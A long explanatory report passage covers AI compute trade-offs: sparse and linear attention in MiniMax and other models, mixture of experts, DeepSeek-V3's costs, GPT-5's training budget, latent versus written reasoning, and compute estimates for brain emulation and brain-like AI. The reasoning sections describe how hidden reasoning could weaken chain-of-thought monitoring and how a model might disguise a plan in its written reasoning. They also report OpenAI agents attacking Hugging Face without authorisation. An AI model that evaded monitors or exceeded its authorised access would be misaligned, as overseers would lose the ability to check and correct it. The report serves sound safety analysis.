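M2 therefore needs about a third as much arithmetic as the other model at 8,000 tokens, the same amount at about 60,000, and twice as much at its limit of 192,000. For many uses, full attention in a model with fewer active parameters took less arithmetic. But MiniMax had to give up the million-token texts that its earlier models could handle, and long programming tasks were making such texts more valuable.

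### Sparse attention in M3

M3 handles a million tokens again, this time with sparse attention, which keeps the ordinary comparison but applies it only to a few selected parts of the text. In the version that Lai and colleagues describe, a small selector scores every earlier token and rates each block of 128 tokens by its highest-scoring token. The main attention then processes only 16 blocks, the current one and the highest-rated others, so it covers 2,048 tokens whether the text has ten thousand or a million.

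The selector still has to look at everything, so the cost keeps a quadratic part:

H′d′N² + 4HdN × 2,048,

where H′ and d′ are the selector's number of heads and their size. With 64 main heads of 128 numbers and 4 selector heads of the same size, the formula reproduces the published result, a 28.4-fold reduction in attention arithmetic at a million tokens. Nearly nine tenths of what remains is the selector's work. The reduction can never exceed 32-fold in this configuration, however long the text, and at 8,000 tokens it is less than twofold.

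DeepSeek's sparse attention has the same limitation. *MISA* (2026) reports that the 64-head selector in DeepSeek-V3.2 becomes the largest use of compute on long texts. Using only 8 heads for each token gave the same results as using all 64 on a standard long-text test. Developers of sparse models can therefore save more compute by making the selector sparse as well.

Lai and colleagues trained matched models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. The model that used sparse attention almost from the start scored 67.2 on MMLU, against 67.0 for full attention, and 77.5 against 75.0 on a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens. A second model, converted to sparse attention late in training, was somewhat worse at school mathematics and programming but close overall. After extra training on long texts, the converted model almost matched full attention at 128,000 tokens, averaging 45.9 against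 46.5 on one set of tests and 72.1 against 72.0 on another. It scored about two points lower on tasks that involve searching through documents, and the researchers list the remaining retrieval gap as future work. The longest texts in these comparisons were about an eighth of the length for which MiniMax advertises its largest savings.

MiniMax has published several different speed-ups for M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, traces the most exact figures to a diagram that an executive posted in May 2026. According to the diagram, at a million tokens M3 reads a prompt 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast. In its launch announcement, MiniMax rounds these figures to more than 9 and more than 15, and puts M3's compute per token at a twentieth of the previous generation's. Lai and colleagues measured speed-ups of 14.2 for reading and 7.6 for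 generation. They compared two kinds of attention with the same heads, whereas MiniMax names M2 as the baseline for its launch figures, and M3 differs from M2 in more than its attention. All these gains are smaller than the 28.4-fold reduction in attention arithmetic because that count omits the time taken to select and gather scattered blocks.

The comparison with M2 also makes M3 look better than a comparison with MiniMax-01 would. M2 never supported more than 192,000 tokens, so nobody could use it at a million. By the formulas above, M2 would need about 1,540 billion FLOP per token at that length, and MiniMax-01 about 420 billion. A twentieth of M2's compute is roughly a fifth of MiniMax-01's, so much of the twentyfold saving reverses an increase that MiniMax had accepted with M2. On short prompts, M3 needs over twice M2's arithmetic because it uses 23 billion parameters per token. MiniMax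 also charges a higher rate for inputs above 512,000 tokens, so long texts evidently still cost the company more to process.

Lai and colleagues say they kept ordinary attention so that they could reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. They chose the size and number of blocks partly to suit GPUs. This is an example of the hardware lottery within a single company, which preferred the efficient method closest to what its chips already did well.

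### Developers who kept linear attention

Other developers judged linear attention ready for use. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three linear layers before each full-attention layer. The largest model has 60 layers, 15 of which use full attention. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also replaces most full-attention layers with linear ones.

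The Korean model Solar Open 2 has the same three-to-one pattern. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the model's memory and computation for a million tokens at about a quarter of what full attention in every layer would need. That is close to the most this design can save on very long inputs, because a quarter of the layers still use full attention. MiniMax-01's pattern could save up to eightfold. Solar's developers accepted a smaller possible saving in return for more layers that can look up any earlier token exactly.

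SK Telecom has also adopted sparse attention. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's 688-billion-parameter model, which attends to 2,048 positions for each token, the same number as MiniMax's. The paper reports no loss of quality on long texts.

Other companies used linear methods despite MiniMax's objections in 2025. They may have had better methods or software, or tolerated weaknesses that MiniMax would not. The companies trained models with different numbers of parameters on different data, so their test scores cannot show which of these explanations apply.

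### Mixture of experts

MiniMax changed its models' attention mechanism twice but used a mixture of experts every time. In such a model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. M2 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so no person decides what each expert should handle.

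M3 has about 428 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion for each token. By the usual rule of two operations per active parameter, that is about 46 billion FLOP per token, not counting the comparisons in attention. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would need about 856 billion. But M3 still needs memory for all its weights, about 428 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter.

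Memory and arithmetic can therefore limit different parts of the design. MiniMax-01's engineers wanted to process a million tokens on a single machine with eight GPUs and 640 gigabytes of memory, so they capped the model at 500 billion total parameters. Within that cap, they used smaller experiments and a fitted formula to choose how many parameters should be active given their training budget.

Their experiments support the design. A mixture with 24 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, clearly outperformed an ordinary 7-billion-parameter network at equal compute. For M2, the engineers also compared large and small experts while holding total parameters, active parameters and training data constant. Replacing 32 experts, two of them active, with 128 smaller ones, eight of them active, raised the score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1 and on a programming test from 29.7 to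 32.5, but barely changed general knowledge. Smaller experts may help because they increase the number of possible combinations for each token from 496 to about 1.4 trillion.

This saving applies to every token, whatever the length of the text, and the experts still use matrix multiplication. But the design adds communication, because the experts are spread over many chips and the system has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and bring the results back.

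### DeepSeek-V3 and restricted chips

Communication between chips shaped the design of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 was a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

DeepSeek's technical report attributes several design choices to the speed of the connections between chips. Connections between machines were about a third as fast as those within a machine, so the engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines. They also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. Much of the training used 8-bit numbers, which sped up arithmetic and reduced memory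 use and traffic.

The export rules slowed the links within a machine, but DeepSeek set the limit of four machines because of the links between machines, which are a bottleneck for unrestricted chips too. DeepSeek might have made some of the same choices with H100s. The evidence for the common claim that export rules forced the company to be ingenious is therefore weaker than it looks.

The report's famous cost figure of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The number of hours is plausible. By the 6ND rule, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its rated 16-bit speed. But the report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries, and it is based on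 renting chips rather than buying a cluster.

These omitted costs can exceed the stated cost. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to press reports. A company copying a finished design may need little more than the cost of the final run, but a company that has to find the design must also pay for failed attempts. The $5.576 million figure doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on those.

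### Moving the budget between training stages

OpenAI's choice for GPT-5 was about the training method. Each earlier GPT model used far more training compute than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Both the estimate and the reasons Epoch AI gives for the decrease come from outside OpenAI.

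Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training (learning to predict text) as on all later training. New methods of reinforcement learning for reasoning then made the later stage much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between tests, and the $200 million is a guess guided by the cost of a different company's model.

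OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, this would have required more experiments, more suitable training problems and more time than OpenAI had, while rivals were gaining customers. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

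Total spending on compute did not fall when the final training run got smaller. Epoch AI uses press reports of OpenAI's finances to estimate that the company's spending on compute for research and development was about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. There is also no agreed way to count the compute used in the final run. For example, if a large model generates training examples for a small one, the small model's total could include or exclude the compute used to train the large one.

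Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. In the example above, one tenfold increase would bring the later stage up to the $20 million spent on pre-training. Expanding it further would then be as expensive as expanding any other part of training.

### What decided these cases

A theoretical reduction in compute was enough to establish the mixture of experts because the saving was large for every user, the operations suited the chips, and developers could measure quality in small experiments. Linear attention met none of these conditions fully in 2025. MiniMax had a working million-token model and gave it up, so the compute saved on long texts cannot have been decisive. That saving mattered again once the company wanted long texts for programming agents and had a method whose quality and speed it trusted.

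Companies' own accounts are good evidence of what their engineers worried about, but weaker evidence of which design is better. The report on MiniMax-01 presented the hybrid as superior to full attention at retrieval, and nine months later the company said the hybrid had clear deficits in reasoning. Both statements may have been honest, since the tests had changed. But each also supported the product MiniMax was releasing at the time, and Sun's post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Sun also warns that an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result today.

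Outsiders can check the arithmetic and the finished models, whose weights MiniMax publishes, but they cannot rerun the abandoned versions. The most important evidence against the first hybrid was its weak multi-step reasoning, and neither Sun's post nor the M2 report's discussion of attention gives a score for it.

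## Reasoning in text or in hidden states

MiniMax's choice of attention mostly affected price and accuracy. Developers also choose how a model works through a hard problem, and cost influences that choice even though the options differ in safety. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, which people and monitoring software can read. In latent reasoning, also called neuralese, a model carries its intermediate steps forward as lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. Training models to reason in text has been much cheaper, but hidden steps can be cheaper to run.

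### Getting past the last layer

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many operations it can do in a row before it has to output a token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a LessWrong post, puts the limit at 470 for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers that each do about five heavy operations in sequence.

With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token that the model writes and then reads back carries about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds about 65,500. Attention lets later passes look up earlier hidden states, but a state from one layer only feeds into the layers above it. A result from the top of the network can therefore get back to the bottom only as text. According to the post, however, much of the discarded information may be useless, and a fresh start at each token may let the early layers specialise.

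There are two main ways to avoid this bottleneck. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which feeds the network's final hidden state back in where the next token would normally go. They started with a model that wrote out its reasoning. At each stage of training, they replaced one written step with one or more hidden "thoughts". The training objective favoured thoughts that helped predict the rest of the solution, whether or not they preserved the content of the deleted step.

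The other method, called a looped transformer or recurrent depth, runs some of the network's layers several times before producing each token. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more hidden computation between tokens.

### Why hidden thoughts are slow to train

Suppose a training example contains the worked solution "10 × 12 = 120, 120 × 2 = 240".

1. If the model reasons in text, the whole solution is known in advance. To learn the second step, the network reads the correct "120" from the example and does not have to wait for its own answer to the first step.
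2. The chip can therefore process every position at once, both when it makes predictions and when it works backwards from the errors.
3. If the model reasons in hidden thoughts, the input to the second step is whatever hidden state the network produces in the first. No dataset contains that state, so the second step cannot start until the first has finished.
4. No dataset contains a correct hidden thought to compare it with, either. The algorithm has to start from errors in the later text and trace them back through the thoughts one at a time.

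The size of the delay depends on the design. To train on a text of any length, an ordinary transformer with 100 layers goes through 100 layers in sequence. If it loops its middle 50 layers three times, it goes through 200. Coconut with six hidden thoughts needs seven passes, or 700 layers. A network that passed its final state forward at every token of a 1,000-token text would go through 100,000. Looping is therefore much easier to combine with large-scale training than a long chain of hidden thoughts is.

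Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) argue in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this conflict is hard to escape. They studied transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems that enough parallel processors could solve in a fixed number of steps. They attribute this limit to the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train, and conclude that any model trained at massive scale will probably have similar limits.

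Replacing attention with a recurrent state does not necessarily remove the limit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Merrill and others later extended the result to state-space models such as Mamba, which also train in parallel. Written steps get around the limit because a model can write as many as it needs when it is used and still train in parallel on existing text.

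Each training step also takes longer in a deep network, which matters because developers rarely let a training run last more than six months. If a step takes ten seconds, six months is enough for about 1.6 million steps. With a network ten times as deep, it is enough for only 160,000. Developers can compensate by processing more examples in each step, but beyond a certain number, extra examples bring little benefit.

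### Hidden states that learn from text

In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) timed one round of training on a 128-token input with different numbers of hidden steps. With a Coconut-style method, the time rose in proportion to the number of steps and was about ten times as long at ten steps. The time stayed nearly constant with their own method, Thinking States.

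A model with Thinking States reasons while it reads the question. It takes in a few tokens at a time, and after each chunk a small extra layer writes a short thought in words. Another layer compresses the thought into a fixed-size state, which the network adds to the next chunk. If the question says that a coin starts at heads and that Alice and then Bob flip it, the thoughts are "heads", "tails" and "heads". Because the training data includes the correct thought for every chunk, the network can process all the chunks in parallel during training, as it does with ordinary text.

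The tenfold increase is in time, and the amount of arithmetic need not rise nearly as much. A hidden thought takes about as many FLOP as a written token, so most of the extra time comes from doing the steps in sequence. Amos and colleagues also processed only one example at a time when they measured this, and a developer could use some of the idle capacity by processing several together.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60.5% of school mathematics problems with written reasoning. With Thinking States it solved 42.2% and was 2.7 times as fast. With Coconut it solved only 32.7%, slightly fewer than a model that answered immediately, and was 3.1 times as fast. Increasing the number of Coconut's thoughts from 6 to 21 did not improve accuracy and removed most of the speed advantage.

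Thinking States did better on other tasks. It matched written reasoning on questions that combine two facts, and was about 1.2 times as fast. In another task, models tracked a coin through a series of flips. After training on at most 10 flips, a smaller model with Thinking States was right 98% of the time on sequences of 10 to 100 flips. The model that wrote out its steps was right 12% of the time, far worse than guessing, so it evidently stopped giving usable answers on longer sequences.

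One weakness of Thinking States is that the model starts reasoning before it has read the final question. Moving that question to the start of the problems the model had got wrong raised its overall mathematics score from 42.2% to 48.7%. The method also needs worked solutions for training, and the researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work. But these solutions make training fast, and they keep the model's reasoning readable because it is in words before the network compresses it.

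### Cheaper to run

Hidden thoughts make a model cheaper to run because one of them can replace several written tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained or obtained two small models for each of several training methods and tested them on school mathematics. One method, CODI, teaches a model to reason both in text and in hidden thoughts, and trains its internal state at a key token during hidden reasoning to match its state at that token during written reasoning. The step counts in the table include both hidden thoughts and written tokens.

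| Method | GPT-2 Small: correct | Steps | Llama 3.2 1B: correct | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 3.2 | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 31.0 | 59.4% | 29.7 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 35.7% | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 56.0% | 13.2 |

Coconut used about a third as many steps as written reasoning but solved fewer problems. An earlier study reported a better result, 45.3%, for Coconut with the Llama model. CODI solved nearly as many problems as written reasoning on both models, with less than half the steps.

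A saving like this is worth the extra training cost only if people use the model enough. Suppose hidden reasoning works equally well but costs ten times as much to fine-tune and a third as much to run. The developer spends an extra nine times the text version's fine-tuning cost and saves two thirds of its running cost. Hidden reasoning is then cheaper overall if running the text version would cost more than 13.5 times as much as fine-tuning it. A popular model's running cost could exceed that, since fine-tuning is often a small part of the budget. If pre-training also cost ten times as much, the developer would have to recover a far larger sum.

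The growth of reinforcement learning also weakens the case for text. During reinforcement learning, a model that reasons in text has to generate its attempts one token at a time, so it loses much of its speed advantage in training. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* therefore predicts that hidden reasoning will become more attractive as developers move compute from pre-training to later training. Text would keep some of its advantage, because once an attempt is complete, the algorithm can learn from all its written tokens in parallel but has to process hidden thoughts in order.

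Companies have also claimed that latent reasoning greatly reduces running costs. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that a 150-million-parameter latent-reasoning model from the company Pathway solved almost 30% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. By the company's account, a small OpenAI model scored slightly higher but cost about 11 times as much to run. Many models score far higher on this test, and the comparison does not show whether the saving would hold at those scores.

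*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) cites unnamed studies in which looped transformers used 50–90% less computing power for equal performance. Each loop still requires computation, so the savings must come from using a smaller network or writing fewer tokens.

### What each kind of reasoning can compute

In theory, hidden reasoning also needs fewer steps for some problems. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on the results of others. Similarly, a knockout tournament with 1,024 players takes 1,023 matches but only ten rounds, because the matches in each round can be played at once. In their constructions, written reasoning does the equivalent of one match per step, while hidden reasoning does a whole round.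 They prove that, under standard assumptions, hidden reasoning can solve problems that written reasoning cannot when the number of steps is small compared with the input.

Fewer steps do not always mean less computation. The hidden state has to hold the results of a whole round, so in this construction the model gets larger as the number of calculations grows. A looped transformer also reprocesses the whole text on every loop. Xu and Sato argue that a loop still takes about as long as a written step, because memory rather than arithmetic limits how fast a model writes tokens.

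Written reasoning has an advantage on problems where randomness helps, such as counting the ways to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. Exact counting is often infeasible, but random sampling can sometimes give a good estimate. A model that reasons in text can do this kind of sampling because it picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Xu and Sato analyse hidden-state methods that have no randomness between steps, and prove that written reasoning can estimate some quantities that these methods cannot.

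*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* claims that hidden reasoning is strictly more powerful in the limit. This is compatible with Xu and Sato's result if the model can also write text whenever that works better.

### Reading hidden thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut uses its hidden thoughts to explore several lines of reasoning at once, as researchers had suggested and the theory allows. They cut the hidden reasoning short and made the models answer early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their six hidden thoughts to reach the answer they gave with all six. Models that reasoned in text needed 47–98% of their written steps.

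They then trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after hidden reasoning, so that the training data was the same for all three modes. On the logic puzzles, hidden reasoning with Coconut did no better than answering immediately, and with CODI the two differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The earlier success of latent models on such puzzles therefore probably came from their training, not from the hidden reasoning.

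The models did use their hidden thoughts on school mathematics, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read them. They compared each thought with the network's vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lists for successive thoughts included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. When they also counted numbers from the question, they found a complete correct solution in 65–93% of the problems the models got right. They found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2–8% of the time, so they were not simply finding whatever they looked for.

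In a second method, which did not need a known solution, the researchers guessed which calculation a thought represented, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the thought changed as expected. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they recovered a line of reasoning behind 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67% if it had to pass all three. For Coconut on the larger Llama model, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower.

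These results are encouraging, but monitoring a model for safety would be harder. Both methods worked much less well when the model's answer was wrong, and a monitor is most useful when a model does something unexpected. The problems were also simple arithmetic, in which each thought tends to correspond to a number. Both Coconut and CODI had learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that hidden reasoning may be harder to read in models that learn it during pre-training.

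### How much the text reveals

Written reasoning has already helped people investigate AI systems. OpenAI caught misaligned behaviour in a model during training by monitoring its chain of thought (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

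But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers shortened a model's stated reasoning, reworded it or added errors. The answer often stayed the same, so it may not have depended much on the text. Other researchers think some of these tests are too strict, because a hint in the question can influence the written reasoning even if the model never mentions it. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too.

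Monitoring can also get harder while a model still reasons in text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says preserving monitorability is a core research goal, but that developers also need ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

A written chain of thought limits how much reasoning a model can hide, even when the text is unfaithful. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that models already do hidden computation throughout a written chain of thought, but this computation stays shallow because only text can carry results back to the first layer. A model that needs thousands of steps in a row to plan something therefore has to write some of the plan down, though it might disguise the meaning. With long chains of hidden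 thoughts, it would not have to write down any of the plan.

### Whether readable reasoning was luck

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* argues that developers adopted written reasoning purely to make models more capable, and that it "coincidentally was very good for safety". Developers could therefore read a model's reasoning without having to accept a less capable model.

That seems right about the motive, but the coincidence can be partly explained. People have written an enormous amount of text, including many worked solutions, so a model can learn to reason in text by training on known examples in parallel. Its reasoning then resembles what people write, so they can read it. No comparable collection of hidden thoughts exists. Developers were still lucky that learning from human text worked so well, and nothing guarantees that text will remain the option that needs the least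 computing.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives other arguments for a shift, but they are mostly suggestive. Some people report thinking without words, and Albert Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Training may also find better procedures when it can adjust hidden steps directly, without expressing them as tokens. Researchers are working on the obstacles, for instance by tracing errors back through only the last few loops, which reduces the computation needed to train looped models.

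On the other hand, a model eventually has to produce emails and programs, so if it reasoned in very different concepts, it would have to translate them back. Reasoning in words may also be more accurate, because choosing a definite token removes the small errors that can build up in a list of numbers. Another commenter suggests that a model can review its written reasoning, find a mistake and learn from a corrected version, which may be harder when the reasoning is hidden.

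Companies have commercial reasons to favor both readable and hidden reasoning. Developers use readable reasoning to find faults and detect misuse, and customers use it to improve their prompts. But Kahn notes that hidden reasoning makes it harder for a rival to train a cheaper model on a leading model's outputs. He doubts that companies would keep reasoning readable for long if hidden reasoning made models much more capable, but is undecided about which kind will win.

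### Astra's looped layers

One of the post's arguments against a shift was that nobody had made latent reasoning work at scale. In September 2026, The Information, a technology publication, reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki also said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and promised more details.

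If so, Astra is still far from reasoning mainly in hidden states. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* uses the word "neuralese" only for models that can do more than 10,000 heavy operations in a row without passing through text. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, but if it is the same as Qwen3-235B's, 470 operations, twice that depth would be 940, and Astra would still have to write out any long piece of reasoning.

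Many safety researchers were alarmed anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could copy the method and use more loops. Each extra loop could save a little money or improve performance, with no obvious stopping point.

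Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, replied that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on a precise technical standard for the whole industry. The standard could cap the number of operations a model can do in a row between readable tokens. Outsiders could check such a cap only if developers disclosed their architectures, and OpenAI has so far given only a comparison with a model whose depth is secret.

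## Estimates and forecasts for routes not yet taken

Looped layers are a modest change to the transformer. Some researchers expect advanced AI to arrive by a route that differs much more from today's. One such route is to copy a particular human brain in software. Another is to build an algorithm that invents the AI, much as evolution produced people. A third is to work out how the brain learns and run the same procedure on ordinary chips. Nobody has completed any of these routes, so the evidence consists of estimates of how much computing they would need and arguments about what the resulting AI would be like.

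### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation needs a scan of one brain, rules for how its neurons respond and change, and a fast enough computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the speed a computer would need to emulate a human brain in real time. They also extrapolated two price trends to estimate when a million dollars would first buy that speed.

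| What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of whole groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolites in each part of a neuron | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

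The roadmap's electrical model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments. Updating each one takes about 1,000 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, so the model needs 10²² operations a second. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the levels that need 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ were the most plausible. The highest figure is ten million times the lowest because nobody knew how much of the brain's chemistry an emulation could leave out, which is also the unresolved question in Chirimuuta's argument.

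The hardware forecast has held up fairly well. For a project with a billion dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom moved the dates for ordinary computers 19 years earlier, which gives 2023 for spiking neurons. The supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022 and cost several hundred million dollars. But nobody has emulated a human brain on it, because computing speed was not the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the summary of a new survey of the field, attributes this to a shortage of good experimental data.

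The first kind of data is the wiring diagram. The same summary shows the cost of mapping falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost roughly the summary's budget of $100 billion. Reaching that price depends on software doing nearly all the checking. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200–300 million, but having people correct the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

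A wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a brain. For nearly four decades, scientists have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Yet the most advanced simulation of the worm reproduces only basic movement and cannot learn, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical forum memo. The hardest part of emulation is finding the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken over hours and days. Researchers would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) therefore recommends work on animals with fewer than a million neurons, in which researchers can already record the whole brain's activity and test which details matter.

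The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000–40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost $20,000–80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed. Many of the memo's rough calculations were done with the language model Claude. The memo also quotes Schons's guess that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, if work on much smaller brains succeeds. He says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later.

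### An algorithm that generates AI

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two ways of reaching general AI. In the "manual" approach, researchers invent components such as attention or memory one at a time and eventually have to combine dozens or hundreds of them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead search for the network's architecture, its learning procedure and the environments in which it learns. Clune's main evidence is that evolution, a simple process, has already produced general intelligence, but he objects to calling his proposal evolutionary because the search could use gradient descent or other methods.

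He expects the environments to be the hardest part. Rewarding progress towards intelligence directly would fail, since giving bacteria IQ tests would provide no useful signal about which ones to keep. His team's POET system showed a way around this with simulated walkers on obstacle courses. It works as follows:

1. The system makes variants of existing courses.
2. It discards any that are too hard for every walker or too easy for any of them.
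3. It copies the best available walker to each remaining course and trains it there.
4. It also moves walkers between courses, because a skill learned on one sometimes gets a walker past an obstacle on another.

POET can produce only obstacle courses, however long it runs, so its walkers will never learn an unrelated skill such as chess. Clune's team also trained one network to generate training data for another. The second network learned to read handwritten digits from this data four times faster than from real examples, although the generated images looked meaningless to people. Both systems are very far from general AI.

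Clune says that his approach would need extraordinary amounts of computation but gives no figure. Ajeya Cotra supplied one in a 2020 draft report that used biology to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "evolution anchor" assumes that animals' nervous systems together performed around 10²⁵ operations per second for roughly a billion years. The total is on the order of 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take Frontier almost two quadrillion years at its rated speed.

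Clune expects researchers to save many orders of magnitude by copying what mattered in evolution and leaving out the rest. To reduce 10⁴¹ to 10²⁷, a hundred times the European Union's threshold, they would have to leave out all but one part in a hundred trillion. That might be possible, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and most lineages never came near it. But the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they can't infer from their own existence how likely that was.

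### The brain's learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts that a "brain-like" algorithm will reach superintelligence and that language models never will. The algorithm would use the tricks that let people invent science and run companies, without simulating neurons or copying anyone's mind. Byrnes argues that its core must be fairly simple, because the cortex repeats similar circuitry about 100 million times and its design has to fit into a small genome. He also notes that the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to it.

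Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a system of human ability from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess implies 2 × 10²² or less. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At their rated 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten H100s would take 23 days to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP.

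His guess is much lower than Cotra's "lifetime anchor". Cotra assumed that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. Cotra then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, because engineered things are usually less efficient than natural ones and existing networks need far more data than a person does. That raises the central estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP.

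Byrnes rejects the factor of 1,000 in an earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He roughly estimates that the hardware of the time needed about 200 kilowatts to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is 10,000 times the power a brain uses. He therefore argues that the original estimate already includes the inefficiency of engineering, and that a further factor counts it twice. He thinks the right factor is well below 1, because code can do some of what neurons do with less computation. For example, thirty neurons wired in a loop can produce a steady rhythm, but a programmer would replace them with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

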